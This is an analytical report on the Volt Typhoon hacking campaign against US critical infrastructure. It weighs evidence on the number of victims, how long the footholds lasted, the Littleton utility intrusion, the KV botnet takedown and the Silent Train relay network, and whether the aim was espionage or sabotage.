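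Victims often can't tell whether they have been compromised either. Cynthia Kaiser, an FBI official, said in 2024 that even organisations that had searched and found nothing might still be compromised. Some didn't know who had access to their security products. Lee expects several of the largest electricity companies can find and remove the group, but many water utilities never will. If he is right, small water companies are underrepresented among the known victims, and the true number of compromised sites will stay unknown.

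Most victims' names are private, so outsiders can't tell how far the FBI's 200 overlap with Lumen's hundreds, and adding the two figures could count the same victim twice. Littleton is unusual because its manager speaks publicly. Sometimes even the government doesn't know a victim's name at first. A software or communications company notices the victim and tells CISA, and officials then need a court order to learn who it is.

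One entry on a victim list can also stand for many organisations. The victims Lumen identified include managed service providers, which run computer systems for other companies. If a provider looks after fifty water companies, an intruder who controls its management system may be able to reach all fifty. A victim count might include only the provider, but counting all fifty companies would also be wrong unless someone had confirmed that the intruder entered their networks.

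It isn't always clear which intrusions belong to the campaign. Dragos says a second group, which it calls Sylvanite, breaks into utilities and passes the access to Volt Typhoon. Sylvanite has targeted organisations in North America, Europe, South Korea, Guam, the Philippines and Saudi Arabia. An organisation that Sylvanite has entered, but whose access it hasn't yet passed on, could reasonably be counted as a victim of either group.

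These figures are running totals. The hundreds that Lumen counted accumulated over about three years, and some victims presumably removed the intruders during that time. A plan for simultaneous disruption would depend on how many footholds the group held at once, and no published figure gives that number.

### What share of utilities this represents

These counts don't show what share of US water or electric utilities Volt Typhoon entered, because the FBI's 200 probably included other kinds of organisation and Lumen's notifications aren't broken down by sector.

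Even with a breakdown, a share based on known victims would leave out undiscovered footholds. It would also be a poor measure of possible harm, because Littleton and a utility serving a million people would each count as one victim, and a port may depend on a single local water company. Lawler points out that disrupting tens or hundreds of small utilities at once could still have a big impact.

There is therefore strong evidence that Volt Typhoon reached a range of sectors, but much weaker evidence that it reached organisations throughout the country. It got into organisations in all four of the systems that a takeover by sabotage would need to disrupt, though the known intrusions were mostly into office networks. It reached dozens of organisations, and probably hundreds, over several years. But no count shows what share of the country's utilities it entered, and many of its targets were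 connected to military interests in the Pacific. A group with those priorities would have little reason to enter every water company in the Midwest, so the counts are weak evidence of how many it could have entered if it had tried.

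## How long did the footholds last, and how were they found?

Some of Volt Typhoon's footholds lasted at least five years. The best-documented one had lasted about nine months when the FBI told the victim about it. No one has published an average duration for the campaign. In most publicly documented cases, victims learned of the intruder from someone else.

### How the start date moved back

Microsoft's investigation began with an attack on a port in Houston in August 2021. John Lambert, who founded Microsoft's threat intelligence team, described on the podcast Malicious Life how his analysts examined the evidence the hackers had left there. That November, the FBI warned that somebody was exploiting a zero-day in FatPipe, a VPN product, to plant backdoors, but at the time nobody had a reason to connect this to the Houston attack.

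The analysts found the intruders partly because the group protected its communications with the same unusual encryption key in different attacks. They could look for the key elsewhere and work out where the group had been and when. About a year after the Houston attack, the group hit one of Guam's three telecommunications companies, and that autumn it hit a second. By the winter of 2023, the analysts were seeing more and more American victims, including water companies in several states.

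The New York Times, excerpted in GigaLaw's *Microsoft, NSA Express Concerns Over Chinese Code Found in Guam*, dates the discovery of suspicious code in Guam's telecoms to around February 2023. That is later than Lambert's dates for the attacks, perhaps because investigators took some time to find the code. Even if they learned of it only in February, Microsoft and American intelligence agencies knew about Guam about three months before the public did.

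Microsoft disclosed the campaign on 24 May 2023 in *Volt Typhoon targets US critical infrastructure with living-off-the-land techniques*. Security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published a joint advisory the same day, as The Record's *Chinese state-backed hacking group compromised US critical infrastructure orgs* reported. Microsoft wrote that the group had been active since mid-2021. It also wrote that it couldn't see parts of the group's activity and was going public partly so that others would investigate.

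In February 2024, CISA and its partners reported "indications" that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The earliest entries must date from early 2019 or earlier, more than two years before Microsoft's start date. Those footholds were already about two and a half years old when Microsoft's analysts were examining the Houston evidence, and over four years old by the time of the public disclosure.

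The agencies don't say how many victims this applies to or which sectors they were in. The five years of access also may not have been continuous. If an owner had unknowingly locked the group out in the third year and the group had broken in again six months later, investigators might see only the first and last traces. A gap like that may not matter much for espionage, but it could ruin a plan for sabotage, since the crisis might come during those six months.

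### The Littleton case

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments serves about 15,000 people in Littleton and Boxborough, Massachusetts. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, told The Register that the hackers came in through a FortiGate 300D firewall with a known flaw. Fortinet, the manufacturer, had released a fix in December 2022, but the utility's IT contractor still hadn't installed it in August 2023. The utility has since fired the contractor.

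Investigators traced the intrusion back to February 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*. Lawler has called the flaw a zero-day, but if the February date is right, the fix had been out for about two months by then. The design of the utility's network also helped the hackers. Lawler told the American Public Power Association that anyone with an administrator's password could reach the whole network, and that staff didn't regularly change passwords on important systems.

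The utility was already trying to improve its security when the FBI called in November 2023. Dragos had installed sensors on its OT network that August through a government-funded programme for small utilities, though Lawler has also said the sensors had been there for only a month or two before the call. Dragos also sells a service called OT Watch, whose analysts search customers' networks for intruders, but according to CyberInsider, the company hadn't yet fully connected it to Littleton's sensors.

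On the Friday before Thanksgiving week, an FBI agent phoned Lawler and asked him to click on a link the agent would send to his personal email. Lawler assumed it was a scam, swore at the agent and hung up. He then called the FBI's Boston office, and the same agent answered. Lawler still wouldn't give out his email address, so he told the FBI to come to the utility on Monday, and agents from the FBI and CISA did. He remained doubtful until he saw logs of the intruders' activity, which the new sensors had helped to collect.

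Dragos then connected its analysts ahead of schedule. Dragos (2025) reports that the analysts found the intruders close to the utility's OT, moving between machines through file-sharing and remote-desktop connections. The utility's operations continued normally, and the stolen information included no sensitive customer data.

What the hackers did take is less clear. A Dragos expert told The Record that they were looking for the utility's OT operating procedures and data on the physical layout of the grid, which would help an attacker decide where to strike. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that they stole information on OT systems. Lawler accepts that they got into the utility's servers but told Lyons he "wouldn't say anything related to our substation or our engineering was compromised". Dragos's case study is also an advertisement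 for its products, and Lawler has customers to reassure. Neither has published a list of the files taken, so the theft of OT plans from Littleton is likely but not confirmed.

The intruders stayed for about another month, now with the utility's knowledge. Federal officials wanted to study the intruders' methods, so they installed sensors and asked Lawler to leave the hole in the firewall open. He agreed because he wanted to help catch the hackers, but it made him more uneasy than anything that had happened before. If something had gone wrong that month, the utility would have knowingly left itself open. A week before Christmas, the intruders were out and the firewall had been updated.

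Littleton then rebuilt its whole network, with CISA's help, because copying the old one might have copied a hidden backdoor too. Boston 25 News reported that the work cost more than $50,000. In August 2024, government testers spent three weeks trying to break into the new network, and its defences worked.

Littleton's dwell time was closer to nine months than ten, shorter than the more than 300 days that news reports usually give. Even if the hackers entered on 1 February, the FBI called no more than about 290 days later. The count passes 300 only if it includes the weeks in which the government was watching them. The dwell time was shorter still if it ends when anyone discovers the intruder, because the FBI must have known before it called.

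Littleton may also appear, unnamed, in the February 2024 advisory. The copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) describes a water utility whose network the group moved through for nine months and, in another passage, a victim with an unpatched FortiGate 300D. Both descriptions fit Littleton, but the agencies haven't said whether either is Littleton. Until they do, counting Littleton and the unnamed utility as two independent examples of a nine-month foothold would be a mistake.

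### Who found the intruders

Lawler, Littleton's manager, says the FBI noticed the breach. His sensors then helped confirm where the intruders had been and when. Some summaries give the utility more credit. WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon's Breach* (2025), written for the water industry, states that the utility noticed the breach before Thanksgiving.

Outside organizations often seem to have alerted the victims. Besides the warnings from the FBI and Lumen, Microsoft directly notified customers that the group had targeted or compromised. There is no published count of victims that found the intruder themselves. The port in Houston might be one, because the attack there was discovered before anyone had linked it to a wider campaign, but it isn't clear from Lambert's account who noticed it first.

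Outsiders have an advantage because they can compare victims. One login from a nearby home router looks unremarkable to a water company, but a company like Microsoft or Lumen may see the same router connecting to a port, a telecoms firm and three utilities. Similarly, the reused encryption key meant little until analysts had seen it in several networks.

A warning also works only if the recipient believes it. The FBI's call to Littleton resembled a scam, with an unexpected caller and a link to click, and Lawler was right to be suspicious. It took him a few days to verify the agents. A manager who hung up and didn't call back could have left the intruder in place for longer. Lawler now advises other utilities to get to know their local FBI office in advance so that they can react faster.

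Government teams also searched for the group, but they couldn't look everywhere at once. According to Malicious Life, officials told The New York Times in 2023 that the first searches concentrated on areas with many American military bases. They found that the group's campaign was more widespread than they had first realised. Early lists of victims therefore partly reflected where the government had chosen to look, although it had good reasons for that choice.

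None of the public accounts explains how the FBI learned of the intrusion at Littleton. Dragos told The Record that it couldn't share much about the case because law enforcement operations were continuing. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the hackers made a mistake at Littleton or the government had a method that would find most footholds of this kind.

### Other long-running operations

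In 2025, investigators discovered that another Chinese group, Weaver Ant, had been inside an Asian telecommunications company for more than four years, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports. Weaver Ant was spying, so it presumably collected data steadily, which should create more traffic than a dormant foothold does. It still lasted more than four years, which suggests that the five-year figure for Volt Typhoon isn't an outlier.

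QTFY, the group whose supposed victims the Justice Department later relabelled as targets, began operating in 2018, and the FBI was investigating it by 2019. US officials exposed it only on 26 August 2026, when they seized three of its internet domains, according to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*. Those eight years of operation don't show that QTFY kept a foothold in any one network for that long, and some of its best-known intrusions, at three national laboratories, took place in September 2024.

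QTFY does show that officials may know about a group for years before the public does. Investigators might stay silent to protect a source, identify more victims or prepare a seizure. On a smaller scale, the government watched the hackers in Littleton for a month before removing them. The joint advisory allows victims who need to avoid alerting the intruder, for example for intelligence purposes, to quietly reduce what a stolen account can do instead of closing it.

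Therefore, even if no one has publicly reported an intruder's footholds, the intruder can't safely assume they are secret. Defenders may already be watching some of them, and the owner could have disabled the useful part of the access. The intruder might discover this only when it tried to act.

| Case | Reported length | What the length measures |
|---|---|---|
| Littleton | About 9 months | Entry to the FBI's call |
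| Unnamed water utility, in the 2024 advisory | 9 months | Movement between servers; may be the same case as Littleton |
| Unnamed victim, in the 2024 advisory | 4 years | Period in which the group probably copied account databases |
| Some Volt Typhoon victims, in the 2024 advisory | At least 5 years | Access that the group maintained, possibly with gaps |
| Weaver Ant, in Infosecurity Magazine | More than 4 years | Undetected presence in one telecoms company |
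| QTFY, in CyberScoop | More than 8 years | Life of the whole operation, not of one foothold |

### What the known dwell times leave out

These dwell times are subject to a selection effect because they all come from discovered footholds, which differ systematically from undiscovered ones. The footholds that are still hidden may well be the longest-lived, but short-lived ones can also be missing from the data.

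Suppose an intruder breaks into ten water companies on the same day. Four of them happen to replace their firewalls and reset all their passwords within six months, which locks the intruder out without anyone noticing. Investigators find three of the remaining footholds after one, two and three years. The last three are still hidden after five years. The three footholds that were found lasted two years on average. Applying that average to all ten would overestimate how long the first four lasted and underestimate how long the last three did.

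Searches are also more likely to find long-lived footholds, because investigators mostly find those that still exist when they look. A foothold that lasted two months had to coincide with the search or leave traces that survived until it, while one that lasted five years had many more chances to be found. The February 2024 finding is therefore good evidence that five-year footholds exist, but poor evidence of how long a new foothold will probably last. A takeover plan that needed several hundred footholds to survive together would depend much more on how long new footholds usually last than on whether some last five years.

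The start of an intrusion is often uncertain too. Old log entries are often missing, so the earliest trace that investigators find may be later than the actual entry. The measured dwell time is therefore a minimum, unless investigators have mistaken somebody else's activity for the group's.

A foothold may also survive discovery. In The Record's *The FBI's Brett Leatherman gives the latest 'Typhoon' forecast* (2025), Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, discussed the telecoms companies that Salt Typhoon had entered. The companies had told the FBI that they had contained the hackers, but until they could confirm that the hackers were gone, the FBI presumed they might still be inside. Groups like these set up alternative ways back in, so an owner who finds one can't assume it is the only one. Littleton's decision to rebuild everything makes sense for the same reason, though a large telecoms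 company can't easily do that.

Lawler was the only manager who would talk to 60 Minutes about the hacking of utilities, according to CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. Much of what outsiders know about a Volt Typhoon intrusion from the victim's side therefore comes from one small utility that was already installing sensors and had a month of close federal attention. Other victims probably had less help and fewer records, and their intrusions may have looked quite different.

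Rob Lee of Dragos told reporters in February 2026 that there are compromised sites in the United States and other NATO countries that "we will never find", The Record reported. He thinks finding them is technically possible, but he doubts that many water utilities will ever be able to detect the group, and he expects the country will have to live with some of its infrastructure being compromised. Lee has a commercial interest in the warning, because his company sells the kind of monitoring that these utilities lack, and nobody can check a claim about sites that no one has found. The claim is still plausible, because Littleton, which was better prepared than many small utilities, needed a phone call from the FBI to learn that it had been compromised.

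Detection counts can't settle the question. The security company Trellix recorded a 41.4% fall in detected activity by Chinese state hackers between April and September 2026, but its researchers cautioned that the hackers may have changed their targets or equipment, or become harder to detect. If Lee is right about the water utilities, the longest-lasting footholds are probably in networks where nobody is looking for them, so those networks add the least to detection counts.

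## What happened after the campaign was exposed?

Within seven months of Microsoft's first public report, Volt Typhoon lost its main relay network. It also lost an unknown number of footholds. But it kept breaking into American organisations, using new relays it had started to set up before it lost the old ones.

Defenders can remove the group's foothold in a network, its relays or its ability to break in at all, but removing one doesn't remove the others. When the utility in Littleton rebuilt its network, the hackers lost their access to it but kept their relays. If the FBI cleans the relays, passwords stolen from a water company still work, and the hackers only need another route to it. Their ability to break in depends on their staff, their supply of software flaws and their government's orders, none of which American defenders can easily affect. People who say the campaign failed may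 therefore mean something different from those who say it came back.

### The KV botnet

Volt Typhoon used the KV botnet, a set of hijacked devices under one operator's control, as a relay network. The botnet consisted mostly of Cisco and Netgear routers, according to The Washington Times (2026). Manufacturers had stopped issuing security fixes for many of them. Such routers make good relays because their owners rarely notice the extra traffic and no security team watches them.

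Lumen (2023) disclosed the botnet on 13 December 2023 and reported that it had been running since the beginning of 2022. Other Chinese state-sponsored groups used it too, so a connection from one of its routers didn't prove that Volt Typhoon had made it.

Operators used the botnet's KV cluster of devices for valuable work they did by hand, and the JDY cluster to scan the internet for possible targets. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet*, a follow-up report from early 2024, explains that the KV malware existed only in a device's memory, so restarting a router removed it and the operators had to break in again.

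The first warrant for the FBI's operation dates from 6 December 2023. The FBI apparently sent the infected routers commands that removed the malware and made them harder to reinfect. The Justice Department announced the operation on 31 January 2024.

The operators seem to have noticed almost immediately. They tried to take devices back for eight hours straight on 8 December, about ten hours the next day and one more hour on 11 December. They targeted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all the Netgear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Black Lotus Labs estimates that they reinfected about a fifth of the 3,045.

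The operators also had backup control servers for the botnet, which they began using around 5 December, the day before the first warrant. They may have been preparing for trouble, or the timing may be a coincidence. Lumen blocked all traffic on its own network to the main control servers in mid-December and to the backups in early January. It saw no new control servers that month and concluded that the KV cluster was inert.

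The FBI's commands alone did not stop the operators, who were reinfecting devices within days. Their attempt to rebuild failed because a telecommunications company also kept finding and blocking their servers for a month.

### What survived the takedown

About nine months after the takedown, the security company SecurityScorecard reported a resurgence of Volt Typhoon, with outdated routers again forming a hidden network. A SecurityScorecard executive told Computer Weekly that Volt Typhoon was "both a resilient botnet and a warning", which conflates the hackers with their routers. The group could have become active again, or hijacked more routers, without restoring the KV cluster. The Hacker News (2026) still describes that cluster as having largely gone offline after the takedown.

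JDY, the scanning cluster, survived. It had about 1,500 devices before the takedown, showed no activity for around 15 days, and was down to about 650 devices by mid-January 2024. Black Lotus Labs suspected that the FBI had concentrated on the KV cluster and that JDY shrank because its operators were busy trying to save KV.

In June 2026, Black Lotus Labs counted more than 1,500 devices in the JDY botnet, which had returned to its late 2023 size. The Next Web reported that the botnet had more than doubled, which is true compared with its low point in 2024.

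JDY now starts looking for vulnerable devices within hours of a flaw's publication. Littleton's contractor, by comparison, left a published fix uninstalled for about eight months. According to Security Affairs' *JDY Botnet Evolves After KV Takedown, Targets Military Networks*, JDY collects information that other tools can use, but doesn't break into anything itself. The largest share of the addresses it targeted belonged to the US military and associated organisations. Researchers suspect that its operators offer it to several hacking groups, so a scan from JDY isn't necessarily the start of a Volt Typhoon intrusion.

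### Silent Train

The replacement for the KV cluster was already in use when the FBI acted. Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026), published on 28 October, dates the first consistent activity to November 2023, shortly before the takedown. The group used the network more heavily after the takedown but had built it before, contrary to the headline of DiMolfetta's article, which says the group built it "following US crackdown". The group may have started early because the public warnings of May 2023 had already described its use of home and small-office devices, though this is a guess.

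Silent Train is more a procedure than a fixed network. For each session, an operator starts from a rented server outside the United States and connects through hijacked devices in other countries. The traffic then leaves through a hijacked device inside the United States, so the victim sees an American address. Help Net Security reports that there can be up to six relays between the operator and the victim. Sessions average about four hours. Afterwards, the operators delete their files from the disposable relays, and they use a different chain for the next session.

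Lumen's Michael Horka told Kapko that the group could build a new chain in less than two minutes. He said the number of devices in the network at any given moment is "effectively close to zero". The FBI could send commands to the KV routers because they stayed infected between operations, but with Silent Train there may be no infected devices left to clean by the time anyone obtains a warrant.

The hackers used more than 27 classes of device and reserved some types for specific positions in the chain. Clubic's *Pendant trois ans, des pirates chinois ont utilisé des routeurs piratés*, a French news report, gives the example of modems from the Brazilian company Intelbras, which served only as relays. It also reports that in early 2025 the group began keeping hijacked business equipment in service for one to three months. This saves work but gives the owners and outside researchers more time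 to notice the hijacking.

The hackers kept changing the devices they used, but some aspect of how they connected them stayed the same, which seems to have helped Lumen track the group. Horka told McLaughlin that the search often felt like "a wild goose chase" until his team found a recurring network pattern that they could recognise automatically.

Lumen then followed Silent Train for three years before publishing its findings, so it was partially observing the relays the group used for its most sensitive work for most of their known life. The intrusions continued during that time. Lumen privately warned hundreds of organisations, and the investigations that followed uncovered flaws the group was exploiting. If Lumen had published sooner, more defenders would have known what to look for, but the group might also have abandoned the pattern that revealed it.

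Lumen quietly disrupted some of the activity, but Horka says that "there isn't one network to take down" and that the group assembles and dismantles chains every day. His account is hard to reconcile with Clubic's description of the network as eventually neutralised.

Agencies in ten countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, had already warned about such networks in an April 2026 advisory. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes the advisory's description of them as "low-cost, low-risk, deniable". Volt Typhoon was one of several groups using them. Another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon, used Raptor Train, a network that infected more than 200,000 devices and was controlled by a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group. If companies can supply relays to hacking groups, a group that loses one network may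 be able to get another without building it.

This caution slows the group down. Help Net Security reports that each session usually targeted one to five victims, and often only one. At four hours a session, visiting fifty victims once would take between 40 and 200 hours. Building the chains takes almost none of that time, so a takedown that makes the group rebuild them more often would barely slow it further.

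### Why management systems are such useful targets

Through Silent Train, the group targeted the systems that administrators use to run whole networks from one place. Black Lotus Labs counts four confirmed zero-days, in Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. (SD-WAN is software that manages the connections between an organisation's sites.) It counts a likely fifth in Quest KACE, which manages computers. Clubic reports more than thirty victims of the KACE flaw before Quest fixed it in October 2025.

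A management system has a list of a company's machines and permission to send them files and commands. An intruder who controls it gets both and can skip most of the search for passwords and important servers.

If the system belongs to an outside provider that serves fifty water companies, the intruder doesn't need a vulnerable firewall or stolen password for each one. The intruder's commands would also look like the provider's ordinary maintenance. In some real cases, investigators found that the hackers had used the systems' own remote-control and file-transfer functions, then erased or altered the logs.

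Hackers got into four American internet providers through a flaw in Versa Director, software that providers use to manage their networks, according to ITPro's *Volt Typhoon is wreaking havoc again*. They installed a program that stole administrators' passwords and opened a way into the networks of the providers' customers. When the campaign became public in August 2024, Lumen had only "medium" confidence that Volt Typhoon was responsible, Krebs on Security (2024) reported. Two years later, Lumen listed the flaw among those the group had exploited.

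Reaching many companies this way takes much less work, but the access is fragile. If the provider finds the intruder and locks it out, the intruder may lose access to all fifty companies on the same day. It could guard against that by creating a separate foothold in each company, but that would require much of the work it had avoided and leave traces in fifty places. A provider with a large technical staff is also more likely to investigate than a water company with one IT worker.

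### Did the campaign fail?

In July 2025, officials from the NSA and the FBI said that the campaign had failed to persist in American networks. They had some grounds for saying so, since federal agencies had found the group, published its methods and helped victims such as Littleton remove it, and the KV cluster was gone.

Dragos reached nearly the opposite conclusion for the same year. In its annual report, published in February 2026, it said the group it tracks as Voltzite had broken into US electric, oil and gas companies during 2025. Its chief executive, Rob Lee, said the hackers were still embedding themselves in strategic utilities "to maintain long-term persistence", according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews.

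Dragos says some of this access came from Sylvanite, which breaks in first and then leaves Voltzite to move deeper towards the OT. Sylvanite looks for flaws in the devices that contractors and remote workers use to connect. Lee said Sylvanite's hackers had worked out how to exploit a flaw and were attacking those devices within 48 hours of the flaw's disclosure.

This division of labour makes the campaign harder to stop. Removing Voltzite from a utility's network doesn't stop Sylvanite, which can move on to another vulnerable firewall or try the same utility again after the next flaw comes out. Dragos doesn't attribute attacks to governments, and its report leaves open whether Sylvanite is an independent supplier or another team working for the same employer, but the result for the utility is much the same either way.

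Two unnamed sources told DiMolfetta that hackers had targeted Energy Department facilities over the past year and that several utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon, according to The Vanguard USA's account of his report. These statements also suggest that the activity continued, but neither confirms a break-in.

Not all officials have sounded as confident as those who spoke in July 2025. Alexander Fitzsimmons, the acting undersecretary of energy, told McDonnell in March 2026 that hackers had probably already entered the IT networks of critical infrastructure and were lying in wait. He credited utilities and government agencies with preventing a large-scale breach of the grid. He was speaking about hackers in general, so his remark doesn't directly contradict the other officials' statements about Volt Typhoon.

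Each side has only part of the evidence. The NSA and FBI have intelligence that outsiders lack, but they have an interest in telling China that its effort was wasted. Dragos can look inside its customers' OT networks, but it has a commercial interest in the threat. Lumen's researchers saw the group at work before, during and after July 2025, which supports Dragos on one important point. Lumen had been sharing its findings with government agencies, so the officials may well have known about Silent Train when they said the campaign had failed.

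The two judgments are compatible if the officials meant that the group had lost most of its old footholds. Nobody has published the real rates, but an example with invented numbers shows how this could work. If a group gains ten footholds a month and each lasts a year, it will hold about 120 at any time, though none will be more than a year old. If defenders cut the lifetime to six months, the number will fall to 60 unless the group starts breaking in twice as fast. Faster scanning, a supplier like Sylvanite and access to management systems could help a group replace what it loses.

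A campaign like that would have failed to stay hidden in the same networks for years, but it could still have hundreds of footholds when a crisis came. The newer footholds would probably be less useful for sabotage, since the intruders would have had less time to study each plant.

The officials' claim is therefore plausible for many of the footholds the group held in 2023, but too strong for the whole campaign. The FBI and Lumen removed a relay network, and the authorities and the utility removed a foothold at Littleton. But there is little sign that the group has lost its ability to break in. It has repeatedly found or acquired new zero-days, even after researchers exposed earlier ones.

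The takedown and the warnings may still have made the group's work slower and harder. Horka said the group puts considerable effort just into hiding its important operations, before it even gets into its targets. But the group started Silent Train before the takedown, so it would probably have made some of that effort anyway.

It is too early to tell what effect the October 2026 publication has had. Horka hopes it will make the group's methods harder to hide, but he compared it to dropping a rock into a still pond and watching what happens. A week later, Trellix reported a fall in detected Chinese activity, but the publication can't have caused it because Trellix's figures stop in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Trellix linked the fall partly to shifting Chinese intelligence priorities.

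## Was it preparation for sabotage, espionage or a warning?

Volt Typhoon was probably preparing to sabotage some victims and spying on others, and it may have been doing both to many of them. Nobody has published an order or plan showing what the hackers' superiors wanted, so the public evidence of intent is circumstantial.

Four observations suggest that the intruders were preparing for sabotage. Many victims, such as water companies, hold few secrets. The intruders stole passwords and then did very little. They looked for ways into OT. And many victims are in places that would matter in a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. CISA and its partners concluded that this pattern was "not consistent with traditional cyber espionage". But spying could partly explain each observation, so each is evidence of sabotage only to the extent that spying explains it poorly.

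### From moderate to high confidence

When Microsoft disclosed the campaign in May 2023, it had "moderate confidence" that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024, the US agencies had "high confidence" that the group was pre-positioning itself to reach and disrupt operational technology (OT).

The agencies' claim, made nine months after Microsoft's, was broader, not just the same claim with more support. It covered physical processes in several sectors, whereas Microsoft's was about communications links. The agencies had worked inside victims' networks and seen the group moving towards OT, which probably explains much of the difference.

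Microsoft's report, the first public account of the campaign, treated espionage and preparation for sabotage as compatible. Microsoft described Volt Typhoon as typically focused on espionage and, in a passage quoted by Space War, inferred from the group's behaviour that it "intends to perform espionage and maintain access" undetected for as long as possible.

The high-confidence judgement comes from the US agencies and covers only the preparation. They write that they are "concerned about the potential" for China to use the access. Canada's cyber agency added that the direct threat to Canada was probably lower, and those of Australia and New Zealand wrote that their infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity. In *Typhoons in Cyberspace*, Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that all four allies endorsed the American view. Their support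 adds some weight to it, but less than separate investigations would, because the evidence came from American work at the victim organisations.

### Was there anything to steal?

A long intrusion at a water company could be espionage, even though its billing records are of little use to a foreign intelligence service. Chinese spies do target utilities. QTFY, whose campaign CyberScoop describes as espionage, targeted utility companies and hospitals as well as defence contractors and federal agencies. A utility may be useful to a spy because of who its customers are, or as a way into their networks.

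The observation also fits poorly with the victims named in 2026. Most of the targets Lumen found, such as defence contractors, are ordinary targets for spies, so anyone with only that list would probably conclude that the group was spying. The difference from CISA's earlier sample doesn't show that the group changed its aims after 2024, because that sample came from critical infrastructure organisations and was bound to contain many utilities.

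Lumen has described the group's purpose in different ways. In December 2023, it called the KV botnet essential to the hackers' "strategic intelligence collection operations". By October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA, Lumen believed the hackers were focusing on Hawaii, California and Texas because they were positioning themselves to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific.

### What the hackers did inside

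A spy who has broken into a useful network would normally keep copying files. In its advisory, CISA cites security companies' reports that Volt Typhoon stole passwords and explored the network but took no other data, and says this matches what the agencies saw. Yet CISA also describes a victim where the hackers packed up sensitive files from a server and probably copied them out. The files included diagrams and documents on control systems, relays and switchgear, the equipment that protects and switches electrical circuits. At another victim, they looked through folders containing construction drawings.

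CISA says the group mainly collects information that would help it cause physical effects later. That is reasonable, since a saboteur would need to know how the switchgear works. But a military intelligence service might want the same information to understand an enemy's power system or choose missile targets. The group also deletes logs, so the lack of evidence of other thefts is less informative than usual.

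More ordinary theft has since come to light. Help Net Security reports that the group used Silent Train to take data out of networks, among other things. KeyDrift, the overlapping group's custom malware, copies keys that protect traffic on a victim's network. Someone with those keys might be able to read the traffic, which would be more useful for spying than for stopping a pump. Bamber and Shelley classify the whole case as data theft and call it an espionage campaign, but they also report the assessment that the group was preparing to disrupt vital services in a conflict over Taiwan.

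The attempts to reach OT are the hardest part of the campaign to explain as spying. CISA and its partners saw the hackers try manufacturers' default passwords on OT equipment. In one confirmed case, the hackers moved into a control system and were in a position to reach a second. A spy can learn how a substation works by copying the diagram from a file server, so trying to log in to the equipment makes more sense for someone who may want to operate it.

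This is the best evidence of intent in the public record, and the agencies' argument would be much weaker without it. It still isn't conclusive, because control systems hold information about how a plant runs, which could be useful for espionage, and a hacker might explore further than their orders required. Nobody has published how many victims this happened to.

### What the link to Taiwan shows

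According to McLaughlin, American officials consider the targets great for gathering intelligence, but say an adversary could also use the access to shut off power or close ports. That could cause panic or stop the US military from responding quickly in a conflict. *Κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that draws on the Financial Times, reports a similar view from the US intelligence community, which believes a main goal of attacks like those of Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon is to cripple military and civilian systems so that the United States struggles to respond to an invasion of Taiwan.

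The locations fit this account, but they also fit espionage. The American bases on Guam and in Hawaii would make a port or telecoms company there equally valuable to a saboteur and to a spy who wanted to know when ships were leaving. The geography is good evidence that the group cares about a war in the Pacific, but weak evidence of what it would do in one.

The Greek article also links Volt Typhoon to the People's Liberation Army, and Martin writes that the army's cyber unit runs it. This slightly favours the sabotage reading because a military unit is likely to prepare for war, though armies also do a great deal of spying.

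### How Salt Typhoon differs

Salt Typhoon is a much clearer case of espionage, because it gathered information that China could use straight away. It took very large amounts of detailed information from telecoms companies including Verizon and AT&T. It also reportedly gained access to the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then the president-elect and vice president-elect.

*A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) treats this timing as the main difference between the two campaigns. Stolen information is valuable as soon as it arrives, whereas access like Volt Typhoon's is valuable mainly for what China could do with it later. The paper describes Volt Typhoon as "operational preparation of the environment", a military term for work done in advance so that an operation is possible if ordered.

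Lonergan and Poznansky also argue that espionage and preparation for sabotage call for different responses. Governments grudgingly accept that other governments spy on them, and the United States does it too. After it emerged in 2015 that China had stolen the records of millions of US federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management, James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." Lonergan and Poznansky think that threats will do little to stop espionage. But China has not yet used Volt Typhoon's access for an attack, so the United States still has a chance to deter one.

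Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon look more alike from inside a network. Both groups used legitimate tools already on the systems they entered, and both broke into telecoms companies. An intruder who can copy calls may also be able to interrupt them. Salt Typhoon looks like espionage because it is known to have taken a large amount of information, but that evidence cannot show whether China also wanted to keep the access for a war.

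### China's explanation

China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) published three reports on Volt Typhoon in April, July and October 2024. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesperson’s Remarks on Report Revealing Truths of US Hyping* (2024) sums up the first two and describes Volt Typhoon as an international ransomware group, meaning one that locks or steals data and demands payment. The ministry says US intelligence agencies and security companies blamed China to win bigger budgets and contracts.

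The third report, CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024), calls the case a false flag operation, meaning one disguised as someone else's work. It cites Marble, a toolkit that it attributes to US intelligence agencies. Marble can insert text in Chinese, Russian, Korean, Persian or Arabic into malware to mislead investigators.

These explanations are hard to combine, because if a real criminal gang broke in for its own reasons, nobody needed to stage the intrusions. The gang theory also fits the behaviour badly. Extortionists would earn nothing by staying hidden in a water company's network for years. Marble's existence would show that American agencies can disguise their malware, but not that they did so here, and Volt Typhoon mostly worked without malware.

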